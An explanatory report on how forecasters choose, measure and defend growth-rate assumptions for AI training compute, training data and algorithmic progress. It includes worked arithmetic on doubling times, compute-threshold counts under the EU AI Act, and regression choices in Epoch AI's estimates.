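# Documenting and defending growth-rate assumptions in AI compute and capability forecasts

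## What a growth-rate assumption is and how much depends on it

A growth-rate assumption is a number, or a range, for how fast a quantity grows. Every quantitative forecast of AI contains at least one. To estimate when AI systems will reach a given ability, or how large the biggest training run of 2030 will be, a forecaster starts from a present value, chooses a yearly rate and multiplies forward. The records behind these rates are short, often a decade or less, and people who know the same record well still choose different rates. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps public databases on AI, estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x per year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 4x to 6x. Compounded over ten years, the two ends of that interval give results that differ by a factor of nearly sixty.

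"5x per year" here is a growth factor, the number by which a quantity multiplies in a year. The rate also depends on how "frontier" is defined. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* defines a frontier model as one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

### The quantities and how they fit together

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The European Commission Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes two ways to estimate it. The first uses the number of chips, how fast they ran and for how long. The second uses the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the amount of training data. For a standard language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text,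 so compute rises with the product of model size and dataset size. A developer who increases both in equal proportion would therefore use 4x the compute to train a model with twice the parameters on twice the data.

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, due to better methods or better data. The quantity of data is counted under compute, and its quality under algorithmic progress. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* argues that better data may explain most of the measured gain, and for that reason uses the term "software progress" instead.

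Effective compute combines the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain since a base year

If training methods are ten times as efficient as in the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP achieves what would have taken 10^26 FLOP in that year. Growth factors multiply in the same way, so if training compute grows 5x per year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x per year, effective compute grows 15x per year.

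What most people want to know about is capability, and the simplest link assumes that a capability score gains a fixed number of points for every tenfold increase in effective compute:

score = a + b × log₁₀(effective compute)

The constants a and b come from fitting the equation to past models. Under this equation, growth of 15x per year raises the score by about 1.18 × b points annually, whether the growth comes from chips or better methods.

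Researchers measure capability on several scales that do not share units. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) merges many benchmarks into one score with an arbitrary zero, so a model at 150 is not "1.5 times as capable" as a model at 100. Growth on the ECI is therefore measured in points per year, and Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast in those units over two recent years as over the two before. The time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks that a model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. A doubling time describes its growth well. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes pretraining loss, where lower is better, as a measure of how well a raw model compresses text before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code.

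### Converting between units

One source gives a growth factor, another a doubling time, a third orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year. For a growth factor g that stays constant,

doubling time in years = ln 2 / ln g

orders of magnitude per year = log₁₀ g

| Growth factor per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 32 months | 0.11 | 26.3 |
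| 2x | 12 months | 0.30 | 10.0 |
| 3x | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 6.3 |
| 4x | 6.0 months | 0.60 | 5.0 |
| 5x | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| 10x | 3.6 months | 1.00 | 3.0 |

Percentage growth rates are easy to confuse with growth factors. A quantity that grows 4x per year grows by 300%, not 400%, and "18% annual growth" means a factor of 1.18 per year, with a doubling time of a little over four years.

Claims about product generations also need to be converted to annual growth rates. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports how Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, did this for OpenAI's GPT series, in which each release had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before. A hundredfold step every two years requires growth of 10x per year, which You called unrealistic. Allowing three years between releases roughly halves the required rate, to about 5x per year (the cube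 root of 100 is 4.6), which You thought ambitious but perhaps feasible.

Growth factors multiply, so the middle of a range of growth rates is the geometric mean. The *Gradient Updates* post gives a best guess for algorithmic progress of about 10x per year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. That guess is in the middle of the interval because 10 is five times 2 and 50 is five times 10. A forecaster who used the ordinary average, 26x, would unintentionally assume much faster progress.

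### From a rate to a date

Suppose a forecaster decides that some milestone requires R times as much of a quantity as exists today. After T years of constant growth the quantity has multiplied by g^T. Setting g^T equal to R and taking logarithms of both sides gives T × ln g = ln R, and so

T = ln R / ln g

A forecaster who assumes growth of 4x per year and one who assumes 5x differ by about eight months on when a quantity will reach 1,000 times today's amount (R = 1,000). At 4x, T is 6.91 / 1.39, or about 5.0 years, and at 5x it is 6.91 / 1.61, or about 4.3 years. Their forecasts of the amount in ten years differ by a factor of more than nine. Growth of 4x per year gives 4^10, or about 1.05 million times today's amount, and 5x gives 5^10, or about 9.8 million times.

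If one forecaster assumes growth of 4x a year and another assumes 5x, their forecasts differ by about 16%, both in the time needed to reach a given level and in the orders of magnitude of growth over a given period, because the logarithm of 5 is 16% larger than the logarithm of 4. If the faster rate reaches a given level in five years, the slower rate reaches it about ten months later. Over a decade, the faster rate gives about 7.0 orders of magnitude of growth and the slower rate about 6.0, which is a roughly tenfold difference.

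If g is wrong by a small fraction e, the forecast level after t years is wrong by a factor of roughly (1 + e)^t, while the time needed to reach a given level is wrong by a fraction of roughly e / ln g. At 4x per year, a 10% error in g changes the level after ten years by a factor of 2.6, but changes the time needed to reach a given level by about 7%. A forecaster who is unsure of the growth rate therefore does better to predict when a nearby level will be reached than to predict the level in a distant year. Errors in dates also grow with distance, but more slowly. Each further factor of ten in R adds a little under three months to the gap between the dates forecast at 4x and 5x per year.

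An error in the growth factor shifts the forecast date more when growth is slow, because ln g is then small. For hardware price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a median projection of 1.3x per year, which it describes as close to an earlier estimate of 1.4x. A tenfold improvement takes 8.8 years at 1.3x and 6.8 years at 1.4x. This difference of 0.1 in the growth factor moves the date by two years, more than the difference between 4x and 5x does for a thousandfold increase.

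An error of a factor k in the starting value shifts every date by the same amount, ln k / ln g, no matter how far off the target is. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI infers a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. In tests on models with known compute, those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. At 4x per year, an error of that size shifts dates by about seven months, nearly as much as the choice between 4x and 5x in the thousandfold example. R is often the least well-supported number in the forecast, and changing it from a thousandfold to a millionfold increase doubles T at the same growth rate.

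### Structure and rate

The equations above combine two kinds of assumption. A structural assumption specifies which quantities affect which others and by what equation, such as that effective compute is the product of two terms or that capability follows the logarithm of effective compute. A rate assumption is a number or range that goes into the equation.

Two forecasters can use the same model structure and still get very different results. If both accept the effective-compute equation and 5x annual growth in training compute, but one uses the bottom of the newsletter's interval for algorithmic progress and the other uses the top, effective compute grows 10x per year in the first forecast and 250x in the second. A thousandfold increase then takes 3.0 years in the first and about 1.3 in the second. Better measurement could in principle settle the disagreement, and some published models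 let readers change such parameters themselves.

Rejecting a forecast's structure is different from disputing its growth rate, and defending the rate more carefully does not answer that objection. Figures that Kaplan released in December 2026, which the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarized in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, show why. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same pretraining loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. The later o3, at 0.902, scores 149. GPT-4.5 has a clearly better loss, 0.876, but scores only 137. Reinforcement learning made the o-series models more capable while barely changing the loss. A forecaster could have predicted the fall in loss exactly and still have ranked these models in the wrong order. These are only four models from one company, but GPT-4.5 scores 12 points below a model with a worse loss, and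 fixing that would take another term in the equation rather than a new growth factor.

The product in the effective-compute equation is open to a similar objection, because it assumes that the efficiency gain depends on time and not on the size of the training run. The *Gradient Updates* post discusses evidence that some innovations save proportionally more compute in larger runs. If that holds at the frontier, the two growth factors are not independent, and slower compute growth would also slow measured algorithmic progress. A forecaster who lowered only the compute growth rate would then be too optimistic.

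Even "constant growth" is a structural claim, though it seldom looks like one. The formula for T holds only if g doesn't change. A quantity that keeps growing 5x per year increases a thousandfold in 4.3 years. If it instead grows 5x per year for two years and 2x per year afterwards, it reaches 25 times its starting value after two years and needs another 5.3 years for the remaining factor of 40, for a total of 7.3 years. Two forecasters who made these different assumptions would report the same current growth rate.

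### Counting models above a legal threshold

Lawmakers rely on an assumed growth rate whenever they single out AI models by training compute, even if nobody wrote the rate down. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A fixed threshold covers a few models at first and more every year, and regulators need to know how many to expect so they can staff their offices.

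Epoch AI's threshold report sets out one way to forecast how many models will exceed a compute threshold. It first projects the largest training run of each future year from investment in the computing cluster, hardware price-performance and the length of the run. Investment has historically grown about 3x per year, while price-performance contributes a factor of 1.3x and run length about 1.13x. Multiplied together, these give 4.4x per year, close to the 4.6x compute growth in the median scenario. Epoch then estimates how other models are distributed below the largest one, using data from 2010 to 2024 and adjusting for how many models it expects to be close to the largest. It also projects how many notable models will appear each year, with 18% annual growth in the median case. Finally, it draws that many models at random from the distribution and counts those above the threshold.

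In the median scenario, the number of models above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European threshold, reaches 10 by 2026, 80 by 2028 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure is 61 in a conservative scenario, where investment levels off and few developers stay near the frontier, and 528 in an aggressive one. The first model passes 10^28 FLOP in 2027 in the aggressive scenario, 2028 in the median and 2029 in the conservative. The date therefore varies by only two years across the scenarios, while the number of models in 2030 varies almost ninefold, which is roughly what the arithmetic of 4x and 5x growth would lead one to expect.

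The number of models above the threshold can grow more slowly than frontier compute. In the median scenario, the count rises about 2.8x per year from 2026 to 2028 and only about 1.7x per year from 2028 to 2030, although frontier compute keeps growing 4.6x per year. Once the largest runs are far above the threshold, making them larger pushes few additional models over it. Epoch's sensitivity test supports this, since by 2030 the count depends more on the total number of models and their spread than on investment in the largest run. The 18% figure therefore needs a fuller defense than the 4.6x.

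If a legal compute threshold moved with the largest training run, the number of models it covered would lose most of its dependence on compute growth. In Epoch's median scenario, only 11 notable models in 2030 use more than a tenth of the compute of that year's largest run. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would cover roughly that many whether compute grew 3x or 6x per year.

Present counts are also uncertain. Epoch's search, which ran through mid-2025, found 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch believed another 22 were below that threshold but could not confidently rule them out. It counts a base model and its later variants as one model, so a regulator who counted each variant separately would start from a higher number, whatever growth rate they assumed.

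The political argument over these thresholds mixes rate and structure. In October 2026 the investor David Sacks warned that a draft US bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). His warning is about growth rates, so the formula for T can put dates on "eventually". A company whose largest run today is 10^24 FLOP crosses the threshold in 20 months if its compute grows 4x per year, in 17 months at 5x, and in 40 months at 2x. The choice between 4x and 5x makes little difference to Sacks's point, which depends much more on whether smaller companies keep pace with the frontier at all.

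Other critics object to the use of compute rather than to the growth rate. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argued that the AI Act's compute thresholds may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as training techniques change. Anthropic supplied evidence for that view in December 2026, when its co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to IT之家 in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish credited algorithms with much of the recent gain and warned that a threshold of 10^26 could miss capable models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" allows for Anthropic's largest models having used more. But a forecaster could have predicted the growth of the largest training runs exactly and still have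 misjudged which models a law with a 10^26 threshold would cover. backslashN was worried about treaties, because plans for international agreements that verify compute assume that dangerous models need clusters large enough to monitor, and how long that remains true depends on the rate of algorithmic progress.

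## Measuring growth in training compute and data

To measure how fast training compute grows, researchers estimate the compute used to train each model, choose which models to include, and fit a line through the estimates by date. Each step involves choices, some of which change the estimated growth rate by more than the difference between 4x and 5x per year.

### The compute of one model

Llama 3.1's training compute is easy to calculate because Meta disclosed both the parameter count and the number of training tokens. The largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that makes 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the value in Epoch AI's list of notable models.

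OpenAI published neither number for GPT-4, so outsiders estimated its training compute from the hardware. Leaked data analysed by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which Transformer cites, suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 3.12×10^14 operations per second in the 16-bit number format usual for training at the time. At that speed, 25,000 of them would perform 6.4×10^25 operations in 95 days, but chips in a large cluster never run at top speed throughout training. If these averaged a third of their top speed, the total would be 2.1×10^25, which matches Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4. At 25% of top speed it would be 1.6×10^25, and at 45% it would be 2.9×10^25.

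Sometimes training compute can be estimated only from training cost. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective* quotes chief executive Dario Amodei's remark that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. Suppose that means $20 million to $50 million, and that an H100 chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 operations per second in practice. A dollar then buys about 7×10^17 operations, so the training compute would be between 1.4×10^25 and 3.6×10^25 operations. Epoch AI's estimate for the model, 2.7×10^25, is inside that range, but the top of the range is still two and a half times the bottom.

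The unit of compute can also shift, because newer chips work faster in 8-bit formats than in 16-bit ones and the advantage is growing. In a comment on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov gives the speedup as the usual 2x for older chips and 4.4x for Nvidia's Rubin generation. A count of operations that omits the format is therefore ambiguous by a factor that changes with the hardware, and someone comparing a 2023 model with a 2027 one could mistake part of that change for growth.

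### Which models count

Epoch AI calls a model notable if its paper has more than 1,000 citations, it set a record on a well-known benchmark, it has historical importance, or many people use it. Its list of notable models is incomplete, especially for small models, which are less likely to meet the criteria or to have public documentation, as Epoch AI notes in its work on compute thresholds.

A stricter rule includes only frontier models, those among the ten largest when released. In the May 2024 study that supplies most of the figures below, Epoch AI varied the cutoff from the top one to the top twenty models and found that growth rates stayed fairly stable. The choice of time window and model type affected growth rates much more.

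| Models | Window | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7 to 4.6 |
| Notable | Feb 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4x | 1.5 to 11.8 |
| Notable | 2010 to June 2020 | 3.2x | 2.7 to 3.8 |
| Top 10 | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9 to 5.7 |
| Top 10 | 2010 to June 2020 | 6.9x | 5.9 to 8.0 |
| Top 10, without two AlphaGo models | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2x | 3.6 to 4.9 |
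| Top 10, with them | 2018 to May 2024 | 3.3x | 2.8 to 4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4 to 12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1 to 7.3 |

The 9.5x growth figure for language models is the easiest of these to misuse, because projecting it forward extends a catch-up that has already ended. Language models started well below the largest AI systems of 2017 and caught up around 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3. After that, the largest language models grew about as fast as the frontier in general.

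AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that DeepMind built in 2017, used so much compute for the time that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. The recent growth rate drops from 4.2x to 3.3x per year, which adds about a year to the time needed for a thousandfold increase. Epoch AI excluded them as untypical of machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate training data. That was reasonable for a 2024 study, but it would be harder to defend now that developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which also uses compute to generate training data.

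The two sampling rules once gave very different growth rates. With data up to June 2020, the rate was 3.2x a year for the notable models and 6.9x for the top ten. Starting from GPT-3's 3×10^23 FLOP, those rates imply that the largest model of March 2023 would have used between 8×10^24 and 7×10^25 FLOP. GPT-4 appeared that month at about 2×10^25 FLOP, well inside the range, but the range spans almost a factor of nine. Epoch AI shows that rates of 4x and 5x a year give a narrower range around GPT-4, from 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP. However, the data behind the 4x and 5x rates included GPT-4, so the agreement is only a consistency check.

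The largest models are not always the most capable. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, according to the Epoch estimate that Transformer reports. Measuring compute growth among the most capable models therefore requires a different sample, which would probably give a lower growth rate for 2025.

### Fitting the line

With the sample settled, the calculation is short. Compute grows by multiplication, so researchers take its logarithm and fit a straight line by least squares:

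log₁₀(compute) = a + b × date

Here b is the number of orders of magnitude per year, and 10^b is the growth factor. A slope of 0.61 gives 4.1x.

Epoch AI's later regression, on 428 notable models up to September 2025, has an R² of 0.60, so release date accounts for 60% of the variation in log compute. The rest is variation among models of the same age, which differ widely. xAI's Grok 4 used about 50,000 times as much compute as Google DeepMind's Earth-science model FGN, though the two appeared less than a month apart in the summer of 2025. The regression's results table gives growth of 4.7x per year (4.3 to 5.2), but the headline above it gives 4.4x. Anyone who cites the page should say which figure they used, because the two differ by a factor of 1.9 over ten years.

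The interval around the slope can come from the regression's standard error, as it does there, or from a bootstrap, which the 2024 study used. To bootstrap, a researcher draws a random sample of the same size from the models in the dataset, allowing repeats, then refits the line and records the slope. Epoch AI did this 1,000 times and took the middle 90% of the slopes as the 90% interval.

The width of that interval depends heavily on the length of the window. For n models spread evenly over T years, with a typical scatter s around the line,

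standard error of the slope ≈ 3.5 × s / (T × √n)

A shorter window makes the growth estimate less precise because the data cover less time and include fewer models. If models are released at a steady rate, the error is proportional to the window's length raised to the power of −1.5, so cutting the window from 14.4 years to 2.3 should widen the interval about sixteenfold. In Epoch's results, the interval widened about 9.5 times on a logarithmic scale rather than sixteen, presumably because recent years contain more models.

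The growth estimate for February 2022 to May 2024 has a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x per year. A hundredfold increase takes 11.4 years at 1.5x, 3.1 years at the central estimate of 4.4x, and 1.9 years at 11.8x. The central estimate supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the earlier trend had held, but only weakly, because the interval is equally compatible with a growth rate that had halved or doubled. The full window from 2010 gives 3.0 to 3.5 years for the same hundredfold increase, provided that one rate held throughout.

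Growth at individual companies is hard to measure for the same reason. Training compute for OpenAI's top models grew 5x per year from 2017 to 2024 (interval 3x to 10x), and for Meta's it grew 7x per year from 2015 (interval 5x to 10x). Because the intervals overlap so much, these estimates don't show that Meta scaled faster.

Epoch AI currently estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x per year (4x to 6x) since 2020. A crude check is to compare models from the two ends of that period. Compute rose from 3.1×10^23 FLOP for GPT-3 in May 2020 to about 5×10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, the largest known run, in July 2025. That is growth of 4.2x per year.

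### Spending, hardware and duration

A run's compute is the number of chips, times their speed in practice, times the length of the run. Heffernan, in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*, relays Epoch's breakdown for frontier models since 2018, in which the number of chips grew 1.7x per year, the length of the run 1.5x and the speed of each chip 1.4x. Multiplied together, these give 3.6x per year, at the bottom of the interval for the top ten models since 2018. Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are calculated from their logarithms. More chips account for about 42%, longer runs for 32% and faster chips for 26%.

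Epoch's threshold projections instead break growth down in dollars, and growth in investment accounts for about three quarters of the total. A faster chip that also costs more counts partly as hardware progress in the first breakdown and partly as spending in the dollar breakdown. Run length grows only 1.13x per year in the dollar breakdown, which describes a future in which runs cannot keep lengthening at the old pace. Without any growth in run length, the first breakdown would give 2.4x per year instead of 3.6x.

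The projections use 1.3x per year for price-performance growth, which may already be too low. According to an August 2026 Epoch analysis cited by Heffernan, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023. If investment still grows 3x, using 1.49x instead of 1.3x in the dollar breakdown raises the total from 4.4x to 5.0x.

### A single run and the world's chips

The total computing power of the world's AI chips is growing more slowly than the compute used in training runs, though people often quote the first growth rate as if it were the second. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts growth in total capacity at about 3.3x per year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) measures the combined computing power of the chips sold each quarter, which has grown about 2.5x per year since 2024, after a surge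 in 2023.

These two rates cannot both last. The stock is the sum of past sales, and when sales grow 2.5x per year, about 60% of the stock was sold in the latest twelve months. Older chips soon become a small share of the total, and the stock's growth rate falls toward 2.5x per year. Unless sales growth speeds up, a forecaster who projects 3.3x annual growth in the stock for several years will overestimate it.

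If the largest run grows 5x per year while the stock grows 3.3x, the share of the stock that the run needs rises by half every year. A run that now uses 1% of the world's chips would need all of them after 11 years, or after less than 7 if the stock grows only 2.5x per year. That share still has room to grow. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, and another Epoch AI analysis reports that the total is probably still under half when the laboratories inside Google and Meta are included. Anthropic and OpenAI have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, which they can do only until their share becomes large.

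The capacity of the largest single site is a better guide to the size of the largest training run. Epoch AI found that this capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is again about 3.3x per year. To keep training compute growing 5x per year on one site, a developer would have to make its runs 50% longer each year or use a growing fraction of the site.

Capacity estimates also depend on what the chips are used for. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6x while raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6x. The first figure measures growth in the number of agents the world can run and would badly overstate growth in training compute.

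Company spending on compute is a still broader measure. You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone; OpenAI's spending has grown 3x per year. Annualized, Anthropic's spending in that quarter is about ninety times its 2023 total. Its typical training run grew much less. Epoch AI estimated 3.9×10^24 FLOP for Claude 2 in July 2023, and most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26, so the increase for those models is at most about 26-fold if the Claude 2 estimate is right. Much of the money goes to other uses. In an account of Kaplan's argument, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) lists experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning as uses of compute, which Kaplan still considers perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

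### Why recent estimates are weaker

Laboratories usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes. As a result, Epoch AI's list lacks GPT-5 and any Claude model after 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. The seven models listed after Grok 4 all used less compute than GPT-4 did in 2023, and most have open weights. Of the models listed after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only GPT-4.5, Grok 4, and a preview of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth would have entered the top ten.

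Grok 4's training run is still the largest that Epoch AI knows of. If the record had kept growing 5x per year, it would be about 5×10^27 FLOP in December 2026, ten times Grok 4's training compute. Public data cannot show whether growth has slowed or a developer has trained a model that large without disclosing it.

When developers don't disclose training compute, outsiders have to guess, and in December 2026 Kaplan wrote that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. As backslashN points out, the 10^26 limit that most of the year's releases stayed under includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so a large hidden second stage does not explain the gap between the estimates and the actual figures. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also argued that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26.

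Nesov's revision, in the same discussion, shows how an informed outsider could be so far off. Nesov had inferred the size of Anthropic's Opus 4 models from what the company charges and what the models probably cost to serve. The estimate was 650 billion active parameters (those used for each token) and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives 3×10^26 FLOP under the six-operations rule. After the disclosure, Nesov lowered the guesses to about 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each, which gives 7×10^25 FLOP. The parameter count fell by less than a third, but the total fell fourfold because the number of tokens per parameter also halved and because parameters enter the calculation twice, once directly and once through the amount of data.

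Estimates of training compute based on benchmark scores, which Epoch uses when it has nothing better, are too high for developers with unusually efficient methods. The estimates assume a typical relation between compute and capability, but these developers get better scores from the same compute. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If efficiency is also improving faster than the method assumes, the overestimates grow with time.

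An error that is the same in every year would do little harm to a growth rate, since it raises the whole line and leaves its slope alone. Errors concentrated at the end of the window tilt the line. Suppose that models are spread evenly over T years and that the estimates for the last fraction f of the window are too high by a factor k. The measured growth factor is then too high by a factor of

exp(6 × f × (1 − f) × ln k / T)

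Take true growth of 4x per year, and overstate models in the final year fourfold, which is the size of Nesov's correction:

| Window | Measured growth, all final-year models overstated | Measured growth, a quarter of them overstated |
|---|---|---|
| 2.25 years | 10.0x | 5.0x |
| 6 years | 4.8x | 4.2x |
| 14.4 years | 4.2x | 4.0x |

In a short window, even a few bad estimates can raise a growth estimate from 4x to 5x. A long window reduces their effect but includes years when growth may have been different. Bootstrapping does not reveal this error, because every resample draws on the same overestimates. Epoch AI explicitly assumes that its compute estimates are unbiased and that noise does not substantially invalidate the findings.

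Missing models can also bias the growth estimate downward. If the largest runs go unreported while developers of smaller open models keep publishing, the recent data points will be too low, which reduces measured growth. No one knows whether this effect is larger than the upward bias.

Kaplan's disclosure undermines attempts to extend Epoch's series through 2026 with outside guesses. It does not by itself lower Epoch's 5x growth estimate, because Epoch's list of models ends in September 2025 and excludes the 2026 Claude models. The 4x to 6x interval is well supported for 2020 to mid-2025. No public regression of comparable quality covers the past year, so a forecaster who uses 5x for 2026 is projecting from earlier data, even though the year is nearly over.

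### Training data and the stock of text

Researchers measure the growth of training sets in the same way, with tokens in place of FLOP. According to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026), Stanford University's 2025 AI Index reports that language-model datasets double every eight months, or grow 2.8x per year. Growth between two well-documented models is similar. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens in 2020, and Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 52 times as many in 2024, a growth rate of 2.6x per year.

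The same index reports that compute doubles every five months, or grows 5.3x per year. Since compute is proportional to parameters times tokens, parameter counts would have grown 1.9x per year if the compute and dataset series described the same models. The two series don't cover quite the same models, because the compute series includes notable models of every kind. A dataset figure should also specify whether it counts distinct text or every token the model processed, since developers often train on the same text more than once.

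Unlike compute, human text is a finite stock that growing datasets can use up. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. In their 2024 revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and expected developers to train on datasets of that size between 2026 and 2032.

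The change came mainly from a new view of which text counts as usable. In 2022, "high-quality" meant mostly books, scientific papers, encyclopedias and other curated sources. By 2024, there was good evidence that carefully filtered web pages work as well, and that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of benefit. Both findings enlarged the effective stock. With data use growing 2.8x per year, a stock five times as large lasts about a year and a half longer.

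If training datasets grow at a constant 2.8x per year from Llama 3.1's 15.6 trillion tokens in July 2024, they reach 100 trillion tokens in spring 2026, 300 trillion in spring 2027 and 1,000 trillion in mid-2028. A larger stock of data therefore cannot by itself explain the late end of the 2024 forecast. Even if the stock is 1,000 trillion tokens, datasets would reach that size as late as 2032 only if their growth slowed to about 1.7x per year.

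A lack of text has not stalled pretraining so far. According to figures reproduced by 凤凰网, Anthropic's pretraining loss was flat at 0.279 from June 2024 to February 2025 and has since fallen to 0.237 with Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Improvements in data quality, which token counts do not measure, may explain part of the fall. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports small-scale experiments in which the public datasets of 2025 gave the same performance as those of 2019 with a twelfth of the compute.

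The number of tokens used to train today's leading models is uncertain for the same reasons as their compute. Nesov's original guesses for Opus 4 imply 78 trillion training tokens, and the revised ones imply 27 trillion. With growth of 2.8x per year, that revision makes the date at which Anthropic would need 300 trillion tokens about a year later.

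## Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress

Researchers estimate algorithmic progress indirectly, by taking the growth in capability, subtracting the part they credit to extra compute, and attributing the rest to better methods and data. Economists estimate technological progress in much the same way, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. Any estimate made this way includes the errors in its inputs, which here are the compute figures, the capability scores and the assumed relationship between them.

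Published central estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 2x to about 60x per year. Some of that spread is noise, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things.

### Why compute and algorithms are hard to separate

Add a term for time to the equation that links capability to compute:

score = a + k × ln(compute) + q × t

Here k measures how much the score rises with more compute, and q is the number of points that better algorithms add each year. The compute needed for a fixed score falls by a factor of exp(q / k) per year.

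Suppose that training compute grows tenfold every year and the score rises 10 points a year. Two explanations fit this data exactly. Each tenfold increase in compute may be worth 10 points, with no algorithmic progress. Or it may be worth 5 points, with better algorithms adding the other 5, in which case algorithmic progress is equivalent to a 10x increase in compute per year.

Only models that depart from the compute trend, such as a small model released late or a large one released early, make it possible to separate the effect of release date from that of compute. If release date explains a share R² of the variation in log compute, the standard error of k is 1/√(1 − R²) times as large as it would be if date and log compute were uncorrelated. That factor is 1.6 for Epoch AI's notable models, where R² is 0.60, and would be 4.5 for a sample of frontier models with an R² of 0.95.

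A broader sample helps with this but mixes laboratories whose methods differ in quality. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that laboratories choose how much compute and data to use after seeing how good their algorithms are. A laboratory with better algorithms may need less data to stay ahead, in which case a regression will underestimate the effect of data and overestimate algorithmic progress. If the laboratories with the best algorithms also have the largest datasets, the error reverses. In Whitfill's simulation, where true progress was 45% per year, the regression estimated 93% when the correlation between unobserved algorithm quality and dataset size was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The size of the error depends on how much this unobserved quality varies, which nobody knows. Whitfill proposes running experiments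 that hold the algorithm fixed, or using an outside event that changes a laboratory's compute but not its methods.

### Pretraining loss from 2012 to 2023

Most later work starts from an estimate for pretraining alone. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assembled 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with known parameter counts, training data and performance on standard text collections. They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

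L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is the loss that no model can avoid, and the other constants come from fitting the equation to data. To bring in algorithmic progress, they let each parameter and each token count for more in later years:

N_eff = N × exp(α′ × years), D_eff = D × exp(β′ × years)

Since compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows at the rate α′ + β′ even when N and D stay the same.

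*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) tested about 90 versions of its scaling-law equation. In the preferred version, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a growth factor of 2.7x per year, with an interval of 1.8x to 6.3x, and people usually quote it as "3x". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, which is close to the full interval.

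Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues also extended the trend across 2014 to 2023 and got a total gain of about 22,000x. They warned that they had observed no gain of even 10,000x in their data.

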